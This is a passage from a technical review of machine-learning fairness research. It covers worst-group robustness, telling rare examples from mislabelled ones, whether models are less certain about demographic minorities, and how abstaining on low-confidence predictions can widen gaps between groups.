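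Newer work mostly keeps this dependence. Zhu and colleagues also choose their models by worst-group validation accuracy wherever a validation set exists. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison uses group information to choose the final model, including methods designed to work without it. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), the inferred group labels for the training data could be quite inaccurate without much loss in worst-group accuracy, as long as the worst group's validation loss guided the training. This suggests that a few true group labels in the validation set can matter more than accurately inferred labels in the training set.

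Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, report an exception. Their method treats an example as a probable minority member if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. It reaches 91.1% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds without using group labels for training or validation, and it keeps the model from the last training pass instead of choosing the best one. This is strong evidence that good performance on the worst group doesn't always require group labels. However, the method is guaranteed to separate the groups only when the shortcut is strong, and Li and colleagues say that it may work less well when the bias is weaker. They also fit part of the method on the validation images, and Liu and colleagues count a validation set balanced by group as another form of group information.

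Measuring a method's accuracy on the worst group requires group labels, even when the method can be tuned without them. To choose which groups to label, someone must already suspect what shortcut the model might learn.

### Rare or mislabelled?

An example can also be hard because its label is wrong. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) explain why the data alone may not show whether it is. If a hundred similar images are labeled "horse" and one is labeled "donkey", the odd label is probably an error. If there are only three similar images and one has a different label, that label could be an error, or the image could be near a boundary between classes or be a rare but correctly labeled case. Small groups usually resemble the second situation, with few similar examples to compare. Cleaning data by deleting the examples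 with the least plausible labels may therefore remove correct examples from the groups that already have the fewest.

D'souza and colleagues used flipped and cropped copies of images to tell rare images from mislabelled ones. This works as a test because more examples should help a model learn a rare case but not a randomly assigned label. The test worked for two definitions of rarity: images included once when most others appeared twice, and images least consistent with the rest of their class.

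The altered copies raised the model's probability for the correct labels of rare images, while mislabelled images stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Late in training, the model began to memorise the mislabelled images, and they again overlapped slightly with the rare ones. Making altered copies of only the lowest-ranked fifth of the images, starting from the fourth pass, kept the rare and mislabelled images apart throughout.

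The evidence is plots of the two distributions, which don't show how often the test sorts an individual image wrongly. The test also depends on the wrong labels being random. If annotators consistently mislabel one group, extra copies could help the model learn the pattern in their errors.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, separate kinds of hard example by looking inside the network. At each layer, they classify an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar internal features. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the result of this vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. They trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each image was therefore in the training data for most networks and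 held out for the others, and they measured its average depth in both cases.

| Kind of example | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
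| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images belong in the second row, because the network settles early on an answer that contradicts the given label. Correctly labelled images with a misleading background, such as the birds that look like aeroplanes, also belong there, and a waterbird on land probably would too. Prediction depth can therefore separate some rare examples from mislabelled ones, but perhaps not the rare examples for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

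CIFAR-10 test images with greater depth tended to have a smaller gap between the scores of the top two classes (a correlation of −0.70). The rare kinds of bird in the table's last row should therefore tend to receive low-confidence predictions. However, Baldock and colleagues found that networks trained on different portions of the data usually gave the same wrong answer for images that look like a different class. These hard examples are unlikely to stand out by their low confidence.

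Real training data contains label errors. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, looked for training examples whose features were far from the average of their labelled class. In FEVER, a data set of factual claims and evidence, they found 24 annotation errors in a sample of 100 outliers and 1 in a sample of 100 other examples. In MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. They removed the outliers from the error set of Just Train Twice before the second round of training. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 75.5% to 77.3% on MultiNLI and did not improve on FEVER.

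When more labels are wrong, mislabelled examples can outnumber minority ones, making the minority examples harder to find. Waterbirds has 240 training images in its two minority groups. Flipping 10% of all the labels produces about 480 mislabelled images, twice the number of minority images, and flipping 30% produces about six times that number. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AFR, a method that retrains a network's last layer with more weight on the examples it fits poorly. Its accuracy on the worst group fell from 88.3% with the original labels to 58.7% with 10% flipped and 52.9% with 30% flipped. Selecting the wrong examples may not explain the whole decline, because the accuracy of group DRO, which trains with the true group labels, also fell, from 90.6% to 52.2%.

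Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only within the minority groups. As the share of flipped minority labels rose from 10% to 60%, the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of an existing method, which tries to correct labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most labels in those groups are wrong, so a mislabelled example's neighbours in the same group are more likely to share its wrong label than to have the right one. Jo and colleagues' own method, which selects training examples by their similarity to validation images from the minority groups, still reached 78.3% at that level. It needs correct class and group labels for those validation images.

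## Are models less certain about demographic minorities?

Studies that compare a model's certainty across demographic groups do not find that its predictions are regularly less certain for smaller groups. In several cases, they are less certain for the larger group. The result can also depend on how uncertainty is measured. On the same predictions, one measure can differ between the group the model serves worst and the other groups, while another measure shows no difference.

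### Race, scanner type and breast density

In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues trained a network to sort mammograms into four classes of breast density, from entirely fatty to extremely dense. They divided 108,190 images from 33 clinical sites between training and testing, and used dropout to obtain 100 predictions for each test image. They measured performance with kappa, which is the model's agreement with the recorded ratings beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

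The table gives two of their four uncertainty measures. Average confidence comes from averaging the 100 predictions and taking the highest class probability. Variance measures how much the class probabilities differ among those predictions.

| Group | Share of data | Kappa | Average confidence | Variance (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 71.3% | 3.5 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 70.8% | 3.9 |
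| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 71.5% | 4.3 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 70.4% | 3.5 |
| Other race | 0.7% | 0.625 | 71.4% | 3.7 |
| Senograph scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 | 72.0% | 3.4 |
| Senoscan scanner | 36.4% | 0.641 | 69.6% | 3.7 |
| ADS scanner | 5.4% | 0.599 | 72.8% | 3.2 |
| Other scanner | 2.5% | 0.551 | 73.0% | 5.9 |

Lu and colleagues found no significant relation between race and uncertainty. The model performed worst on Hispanic patients but was as confident about them as about white patients. Variance was highest for Hispanic patients, so an evaluator who checked it would have had a better chance of noticing the poor performance.

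Uncertainty was moderately related to the number of examples from each type of scanner, but the direction of the relation depended on the measure. The two rarest scanner types had the lowest kappa and the highest average confidence, so sorting by confidence would have directed attention away from both. Variance was much higher for the "other" scanners, as expected from the sampling argument, but it was lowest for the ADS scanners, which had the second-lowest kappa.

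The relation was clearest for breast density. The rarest classes, extremely dense (7.1% of the data) and entirely fatty (10.8%), had the lowest average confidence, at 69.3% and 69.9%, and the highest variance. But the model was predicting density, so this result, like the one for race labels in UTKFace, is evidence about rare classes rather than small groups of patients.

When Lu and colleagues discarded the least certain predictions, the effect on gaps between groups also depended on how they measured certainty. As they raised the discarded share from 1% to 25%, overall kappa rose from 0.646 to 0.682. The average gap in kappa between pairs of scanner types grew from 0.064 to 0.082 when they used the highest class probability, but shrank from 0.061 to 0.040 when they used variance. Racial gaps grew under both measures, though less under variance.

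### When the larger group is the uncertain one

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose comparing uncertainty between groups as a test of fairness in its own right, alongside the usual comparison of error rates. One of their data sets is COMPAS, in which the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They use a Bayesian neural network, which stores a distribution for each of its weights instead of a single number. Drawing the weights M times gives M predictions for each defendant, and they set M to 10. If p_m is the probability of a class in prediction m and p̄ is the average, the two kinds of uncertainty for that class are

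epistemic = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ p_m(1 − p_m)

They average each quantity over the members of each group, then divide the designated minority's average by the majority's. A ratio of 1 means equal uncertainty, and they treat anything below 0.8 or above 1.2 as unfair. The designated minority is not always the smaller group. For example, they chose defendants under 25 because the classifier did worst on them.

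| Designated minority / majority | Number of defendants | Accuracy | Epistemic ratio | Aleatoric ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | 3,175 / 2,103 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| Women / men | 1,175 / 4,997 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Under 25 / over 45 | 1,347 / 1,293 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 4.35 | 3.36 |

In the comparisons by race and sex, the larger group has more uncertain predictions. The two age groups are almost the same size, but epistemic uncertainty is more than four times as high for the younger defendants. Group size cannot explain any of these results.

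Kuzucu and colleagues attribute the higher epistemic uncertainty for Black and male defendants to an imbalance between the two outcomes within those groups. But by their own counts, the outcomes in those groups were close to evenly split, with 52% of the Black defendants and 48% of the men reoffending, compared with 39% of the white defendants and 35% of the women. A reoffending rate near one half does raise aleatoric uncertainty, but only slightly here. A model that knew only a defendant's race would have an aleatoric ratio of about 1.05, far below 1.46.

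Miscalibration probably explains more of the difference in confidence. The model was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, so a calibrated model would have had similar average confidence in both groups. The reported total uncertainty implies that average confidence was at least 77% for Black defendants and at least 84% for white defendants, but accuracy was only 70% and 68%. This calculation assumes that the reported values sum the uncertainty over both classes, because they are too large for one class. The model was therefore overconfident about both groups, and its greater certainty about white defendants did not come from better predictions. It missed 66% of the white defendants who reoffended, compared with 25% of the Black defendants who did.

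A second data set, D-Vlog, shows how data preparation can make predictions harder for one group. It is used to detect depression from video recordings of 639 women and 322 men. The data set's creators cut off recordings at about ten minutes, which removed more material from the women's videos because they were longer. Kuzucu and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five models. When the models used only sound, epistemic uncertainty was 1.38 times as high for women, the larger group, as for men, and accuracy was 63% for women and 75% for men.

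When the models used sound and images together, both uncertainty ratios fell to 1.00, but the accuracy gap was slightly wider, at 59% for women and 73% for men. An evaluator comparing the two groups' uncertainty would have detected the accuracy gap in the sound-only models but not in the combined ones.

Kuzucu and colleagues also report that epistemic uncertainty in the Adult income data was 151 times as high for Black people as for white people, who were about ten times as numerous. These figures are too unreliable to be strong support for the sampling argument. The ratio's denominator is 0.0000006, and the reported total uncertainty is smaller than the aleatoric uncertainty it should include.

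### How often do retrained models disagree about the same person?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, test the sampling argument more directly than a single Bayesian network can. They resample the training data 101 times, train a model on each version, and compare the models' decisions about the same people. A person's self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree. If B₀ of B models predict one class and B₁ predict the other, it is

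1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A value of 1 means every model agrees, and a value of about 0.5 means the models split about evenly. With 101 models, a value below 0.7 means at least 19 disagree with the majority.

With random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), about half the defendants in COMPAS had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which sample the model trained on. But the distribution of self-consistency was effectively identical for the two racial groups. Flagging the defendants on whom the models disagreed would have revealed many unreliable predictions, but no racial difference in how common they were.

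Kuzucu and colleagues found a clear racial difference in the same data set, but they measured epistemic variance, while Cooper and colleagues counted changed decisions. The variance for Black defendants was 0.0006, which means the predicted probability typically moved by about two percentage points. A movement that small changes the decision only for someone already very close to the boundary, whereas Cooper and colleagues' random forests changed decisions often. Two variances this small can therefore differ by a factor of 1.55 even when the groups' rates of disagreement are equal.

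Cooper and colleagues did find that predictions were less consistent for men, the larger group, in an older version of the Adult data, although most people had a self-consistency above 0.9. The area between the two groups' cumulative distributions was 0.127, about a quarter of the range from 0.5 to 1. This is consistent with Chen, Johansson and Sontag, who had earlier found that men's incomes in the Adult data were noisier and harder to predict.

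How many people receive conflicting predictions also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for conflicts. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) call a case ambiguous if any two classifiers within about one percentage point of the best accuracy disagree about it. When they searched for classifiers that disagreed with the best one on as many cases as possible, they found that 12% of COMPAS cases were ambiguous. When they instead trained a separate classifier for each person in the training data, forcing it to reverse that person's prediction, they found that 50% were. On records of police stops in New York, the shares were 12% and 53%.

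Ali and colleagues then compared the racial gap in errors between ambiguous cases and cases on which all the classifiers agreed. In COMPAS, the most accurate classifier wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Under the narrower search, the rate of these errors was 23 percentage points higher for Black defendants where the classifiers agreed, but 8 points lower among ambiguous cases. Under the wider search, it was 24 points higher for Black defendants where the classifiers agreed and 11 points higher among ambiguous cases. Missed reoffenders were more common among white defendants overall, and this gap was also larger where the classifiers agreed. A review limited to ambiguous cases would therefore have missed most of the disparity.

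They argue instead that errors on which all the good classifiers agree come from noise in the outcomes, so a fair method should equalise only the errors in the ambiguous region. This requires the classifiers to be flexible enough to capture any real pattern, but their main experiments used linear classifiers, with only seven variables in the case of COMPAS. If the classifiers all apply the majority's rule to a minority it does not fit, they will also agree on errors that do not come from noise.

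Cooper and colleagues report relatively small average differences in error rates between racial groups on COMPAS, while Ali and colleagues' linear classifiers had overall gaps of 19 and 33 points. The two results come from different types of model, so the finding that disagreement is equal across races may not extend to the linear classifiers.

Retraining can also change decisions about text. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained language models to detect toxic comments, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting point for training. The decision on about 30% of the texts could change with the seed. Such changes were more common for texts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. The models often disagreed even about texts on which human annotators were unanimous, so ambiguity in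 the texts cannot explain all of the disagreement. The study grouped texts by the people they discuss, and the writers, whose texts could be removed, may not belong to those groups.

### Flat confidence, uneven accuracy

Uncertainty can also be nearly the same for every group while accuracy differs widely. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, used a Pew Research Center survey of 4,591 US adults. Their models used 66 other answers and personal characteristics to predict how positive or negative a respondent expected AI's impact to be, on a five-point scale. Rafe and Das divided respondents by race and education into 12 groups of 105 to 1,184 people, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data.

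For their most accurate model, built from decision trees, average confidence ranged only from 0.559 to 0.582 across the groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.443 to 0.548. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, by 0.017 to 0.116.

| Group | Respondents | Confidence | Accuracy | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, college degree | 209 | 0.559 | 0.443 | 0.116 |
| Black, high school or less | 198 | 0.565 | 0.472 | 0.093 |
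| White, high school or less (largest group) | 1,184 | 0.570 | 0.535 | 0.035 |
| Asian or other, college degree (smallest group) | 105 | 0.566 | 0.523 | 0.043 |
| Asian or other, some college | 144 | 0.561 | 0.544 | 0.017 |

Group size is a poor predictor of excess confidence. Excess confidence was lowest for the second-smallest group, Asian and other respondents with some college education, and only slightly higher for the smallest group than for the largest.

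Predictions for Hispanic college graduates had both the lowest confidence and the lowest accuracy. Across all 12 groups, the rank correlation is about 0.5 between confidence and accuracy, and about 0.3 between group size and confidence. With so few groups, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Even if lower confidence did indicate lower accuracy, an evaluator would have to notice a 0.02 difference in confidence to find a group whose accuracy was 0.10 lower.

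Calibrating each group separately did not narrow the gap between groups. Rafe and Das predicted a set of possible answers for each respondent, chosen so that 90% of the sets should contain the right one. With one threshold for everyone, the share of sets that contained the right answer differed by an average of 13.5 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. With a separate threshold for each group, the difference grew to 14.7 points. Thresholds for small groups were unstable because they were estimated from so few people, only 32 in the smallest group.

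### When annotators define the groups

Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, define groups by who labelled the texts. They tested 11 models that detect hate speech and divided the annotators into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. They report that some models predicted minority annotators' labels accurately but with low confidence. On one collection of 44,671 messages, for instance, the language model Olmo-7B scored higher on labels from non-white men than on labels overall, yet that group had the highest "uncertainty divergence".

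Uncertainty divergence requires the annotators' labels, so it is not confidence in the sense the other studies use. Urbinati and colleagues compute the squared distance between the model's probabilities and an annotator's label, then subtract the squared distance between those probabilities and the majority label. They record only whether the result is negative, zero or positive, then measure how far a group's mix of these three outcomes differs from the mix for all annotations.

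If an annotator agrees with the majority, the result is zero however confident the model is. If the annotator dissents, the sign shows only which of the two labels the model gives a higher probability, and a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. The measure thus reflects how often a group dissents and which label the model ranks higher when it does. A group that supplies most of the annotations will also resemble the overall mix, whatever the model predicts.

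The group with the lowest divergence differed between the two collections of texts. On the larger collection, it was white men for nine of the 11 models. On the smaller one, which has 1,580 messages but about 27 annotations for each, it was non-white men for ten of the 11. The remaining model's figures on the smaller collection are identical to another model's on the larger one, which suggests a copying error. Urbinati and colleagues interpret divergence as evidence of hidden bias against non-white people, but the reversal makes a general pattern doubtful. Their evidence that divergence is unrelated to accuracy is also weak, because it comes from a t-test, which compares averages and does not measure correlation.

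### Group size or difficulty?

The comparisons that measure uncertainty without using the right answers can be arranged by which group had fewer examples.

| Comparison | Smaller group | Were its predictions less certain? | Was performance worse for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, by race | Hispanic patients (against white) | By variance, but not by average confidence | Yes |
| Mammograms, by scanner | "Other" scanners (against Senograph) | By variance, but not by average confidence | Yes |
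| COMPAS, by race, Bayesian network | White defendants | No, more certain | Accuracy about equal |
| COMPAS, by race, random forests | White defendants | No difference | Relatively small differences |
| COMPAS, by sex, Bayesian network | Women | No, more certain | No, accuracy was higher |
| Depression videos, sound only | Men | No, more certain | No, accuracy was higher |
| Depression videos, sound and images | Men | No difference | No, accuracy was higher |
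| Survey, by race and education | Asian or other college graduates (against the largest group) | Hardly | Slightly |

The best evidence that low-confidence predictions fall on underrepresented groups comes from the mammograms, where the overlap appears only when uncertainty is measured by disagreement among repeated predictions. This fits the sampling argument. But even this measure can miss a small group with poor performance, as it did with the ADS scanners.

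Elsewhere, the difficulty of the cases explains uncertainty better than the number of examples does. This is clearest for age in COMPAS, where two groups of nearly equal size had very different uncertainty, and the group with less accurate predictions also had less certain ones. In the sound-only depression models, shortening the women's recordings affected uncertainty more than the larger number of women did.

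Small groups also make the comparisons themselves less certain. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish uncertainty about a prediction from uncertainty about a measure of fairness. In the mammography study, if the "other race" group made up the same 0.7% of the test set, it had only about 55 patients there, too few to rule out a modest difference in confidence. None of the comparisons in the table varied a group's share of the training data while keeping its cases equally difficult, so they cannot show how much more certain a model would become about a group if it trained on more examples from that group.

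## Can a model be confidently wrong about a minority group?

A model can make many low-confidence predictions about a group and still make many of its errors about that group confidently. Selective classification can test for this. The model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, so the answers it still gives are the ones that a review of low-confidence predictions would skip. If low confidence identifies a group's errors, accuracy on that group should rise as the model abstains more. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five data sets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy on the worst-performing group often rose little, and on one data set it fell.

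### What abstention does to each group

Jones and colleagues chose data sets on which earlier research had found models relying on shortcuts. They grouped the examples by label and by whether the shortcut feature was present.

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Smallest group | Its share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Blond men | 0.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
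| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | Medical support device | Patients with fluid but no device | 4.9% |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of a Christian identity | Toxic comments with such a mention | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | Negation words | Sentences that do follow, with negation | 0.7% |

CheXpert-device has the clearest practical stakes. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. Patients with fluid but no device are the ones a hospital most needs to find, because they may be undiagnosed and untreated. Jones and colleagues strengthened the shortcut by selecting training images so that device and diagnosis matched in 90% of them.

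The smallest group also tended to be the worst group, except in MultiNLI. There, the worst group was usually the sentence pairs with negation words in which the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

The models trained without group labels and without any option to abstain. Jones and colleagues then calculated each prediction's confidence from its highest class probability p. For two classes, the formula is

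c = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives 0 when p is 0.5, about 1 when p is 0.88, and about 1.5 when p is 0.95. It ranks cases in the same order as p, so it changes only the scale.

On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group, blond men, fell as the model abstained more. The more confident the model was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose over some ranges of coverage and fell over others. The gains were small except at low coverage, where few answers remained and the estimates were noisy.

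On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, but more slowly than that of the other groups. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. Abstention therefore cut the error rate by less than a third for the worst group and by more than three quarters for the next-worst.

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with a different measure of confidence, but it did not help. They ran each input through the model ten times with dropout and treated a prediction as more confident the less its probability varied. The results were similar but slightly worse, with a clearer fall on Waterbirds and smaller gains on CheXpert-device. In the mammography study, variance across dropout passes was a better warning sign for some small groups than average confidence, but that advantage did not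 appear in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

### The signed margin

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns using the signed margin, which combines confidence and correctness in one number. A prediction's margin is its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If a model wrongly labels a duck in a field "landbird" with probability 0.98, the margin is about −1.9. Low-confidence predictions have margins near zero, and confident errors have large negative margins.

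With a threshold τ, the model gives a right answer when the margin is at least τ, gives a wrong answer when it is at most −τ, and abstains in between. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with margins below m, the group's accuracy on the cases the model answers is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

Accuracy is the share of cases with right answers divided by the share with right or wrong answers. Raising the threshold a little removes some of each. Accuracy improves if this removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones.

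Jones and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a group's accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if the model is right about at least half of the group at full coverage, and never rises if the model is right about less than half. One condition is that the group's margins are symmetric about their mean.

The second condition, left-log-concavity, limits how heavy the left tail can be. Suppose we start at the mean and move left in equal steps. Of the cases to the left of each position, the fraction that also lie to the left of the next position must never grow as we move. If 40% of the cases below the mean lie beyond the first step, at most 40% of those may lie beyond the second. A normal distribution meets this condition, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, even when it has two separate peaks. Such a mixture can represent a population of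 two groups. If the model is right about more than half of the population but less than half of one group, abstention raises the overall accuracy and lowers that group's.

The theorem fits CelebA, where the model was right about fewer than half of the blond men. It does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device. In both, the model was right about more than half of the worst group, but the margins were asymmetric, with a longer tail on the side of confident errors. Accuracy for these groups rose and then fell as coverage decreased. Jones and colleagues leave open which distributions produce such a reversal.

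### An example with normal margins

Suppose the margins in each of three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88.

| Mean margin | Share of cases answered | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 60% | 68% |
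| 1.5 | 70% | 93% | 99% |

For the first group, 10.6% of the margins are above 1 and 22.7% are below −1, so the model answers 33.2% of the cases and gets 32% of those right (10.6/33.2). The model has low confidence in 67% of its predictions for this group, compared with 30% for the third group, yet abstaining on low-confidence predictions makes its remaining answers for the first group less accurate.

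The second group receives as many low-confidence predictions as the first, but its accuracy rises, so the number of these predictions is not the reason. Sargeant and colleagues, who study the legal effects of abstention, say that groups that already have low accuracy are harmed because uncertainty is concentrated in underrepresented groups. In the margin analysis, such a concentration makes the model answer less often, but accuracy falls only when confident errors outweigh confident right answers.

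The three questions about overlap also have different answers in this example. Suppose the first group has 500 members and the third has 9,500, and a reviewer examines every case on which the model abstains. The small group makes up 5% of the population and about 10% of the reviewed cases, so its enrichment is 2. The reviewer catches 91% of the errors about the large group but only 62% of those about the small one. Of the 172 errors that remain, 113 concern the small group. A group can therefore have twice its expected share of low-confidence predictions and still account for about two thirds of the confident errors.

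### How much should a group gain?

Abstention can raise a group's accuracy but still benefit the group less than it should. Jones and colleagues measure this with a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, they count the right and wrong answers the model still gives, then draw the same numbers at random from the right and wrong answers it gives at full coverage. The reference matches the model's overall accuracy and coverage, but every group keeps the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones.

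In the example with 10,000 cases, the model still gives 73% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones after abstaining. If those shares applied equally to the small group, it would have about 147 right answers and 55 wrong ones, an accuracy of 73%. It actually has 53 right and 113 wrong, an accuracy of 32%. Falling below the 73% reference means that abstention filters out errors less effectively for this group than for the population as a whole.

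The models did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group, even on MultiNLI, where that group's accuracy rose. Nobody could deploy the reference, because building it requires the right answers. Jones and colleagues treat it as the minimum to hope for, because it spreads abstentions without favouring any group. Their Robin Hood reference favours the worst group by keeping right answers from that group first and wrong answers from the best group first. The models were much further below that reference.

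Matching the group-agnostic reference is difficult because the weak group needs a great many low-confidence predictions. If the model is right about more than half of each group, it can match the reference at every threshold only if

(density of the others at margin 0) / (density of the worst group at margin 0) ≤ (error rate of the others) / (error rate of the worst group)

The density at margin 0 is how common cases are at the decision boundary. If the error rate is 40% for the worst group and 5% for everyone else, cases at the boundary must be at least eight times as common in the worst group. A badly served group's excess of cases near the boundary therefore has to be at least as large as its excess of errors, so just having more low-confidence predictions is not enough. Even an excess that large does not guarantee a match at higher thresholds.

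Jones and colleagues also prove that no threshold lets the model beat the reference on the worst group if the two margin distributions differ only by a shift and are log-concave, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. CheXpert-device comes close to meeting these conditions. When Jones and colleagues trained the models with group DRO, which uses group labels, the gaps shrank considerably.

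### Where the confident errors come from

Large networks can learn a shortcut without making any training errors. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, giving extra weight to the small groups. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images and 25.6% of its test images. The widest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group's test images.

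Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a network has to memorise. If the shortcut is less noisy than the features that define the label, a network that uses the shortcut and memorises the few exceptions has to memorise less than one that uses those features. They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 training points. When they replaced the shortcut with noise, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. When they made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

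These experiments measured errors, not confidence, but the explanation suggests why a model might make these errors confidently. Once a model has memorised the exceptions in its training data, they no longer weaken its reliance on the shortcut, so it may apply the shortcut to new exceptions as confidently as to any other case.

Confident errors on this scale also require poor calibration within the group. With normal margins of mean μ and standard deviation 1, the share of right answers among predictions with confidence c is

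1 / (1 + e^(−2μc))

while the model's stated probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2c)). The two agree when μ is 1. When μ is −0.25, the model is right about 38% of the time when it states 88%, and 27% of the time when it states 98%. A two-class model that is calibrated within a group cannot behave like this. Its accuracy at each level of confidence equals the stated probability, which is at least 50% and rises with confidence.

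But we can't expect predictions to be calibrated for groups such as "blond men", because the right answer is part of the group's definition. Only about 2% of the men in the CelebA training data are blond. Suppose a model used only a person's sex and gave every man a 98% probability of not being blond. It would be calibrated for men as a whole, but it would be wrong about every blond man with 98% confidence. Much of the pattern on CelebA could therefore arise even if the model is calibrated for men as a whole, so the results may not carry over to groups that an evaluator defines by age or ethnicity alone. The errors still matter. In CheXpert-device, for example, the worst group's accuracy is the share of patients with fluid and no device whose condition the model detects, which a hospital would want to know.

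There is some evidence that a model can be confidently wrong about a minority group. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) studies models that predict a quantity, with groups defined by a separate attribute. It reports that on an insurance data set, the standard method's squared error for the minority group increased as the model abstained more, while a method with a fairness constraint kept that error roughly flat. On a crime data set, however, both groups' errors tended to fall with abstention under the standard method used there.

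### Gaps between groups at high confidence

In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression on 6,150 Black and white defendants from COMPAS, without using race as an input. They then compared the two groups' test cases within four ranges of confidence. Below 0.6 confidence, the largest gap between the groups in any of four error measures was 13 percentage points. Above 0.8, the gaps were between 35 and 37 points.

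The change is clearest in the share of reoffenders that the model missed, which fell from 54% to 39% for white defendants and from 41% to 2% for Black defendants between the lowest and highest confidence ranges. On New Adult, a newer set of income records, the gap in missed high earners also grew with confidence, while the gap in false positives stayed small. An evaluator who compared groups only among low-confidence predictions would have missed most of these disparities. Similarly, Ali and colleagues found that racial gaps in errors on COMPAS were larger where good classifiers agreed than where they disagreed.

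Ni and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to biased labels. In their account, a model that minimises its training error also learns the bias in the labels, and becomes most confident where the pattern is clearest. Their figures are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because such gaps can arise even with perfect labels.

Suppose a calibrated model makes 500 predictions about each racial group, all with 0.85 confidence. For white defendants, it predicts reoffending in 100 cases and no reoffending in 400. Of the 145 who do reoffend, it misses 60, or 41%. For Black defendants, it predicts reoffending in 400 cases and no reoffending in 100, and it misses 15 of the 355 who reoffend, or 4%. The gap is 37 points, almost exactly what Ni and colleagues observed, even though 85% of the model's predictions are correct for each group.

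The gap in this example comes from the mix of predictions above and below 0.5. Near that decision boundary, the two are likely to be about equally common in any group, so the gap tends to be small. Far from the boundary, the mix can differ widely between groups. Ni and colleagues found that the distributions of age and previous misconduct differed by race among confident predictions but not among uncertain ones. This fits the explanation here as well as theirs. Their result therefore shows that disparities can be largest at high confidence, but it doesn't show that confident predictions are less accurate for either group.

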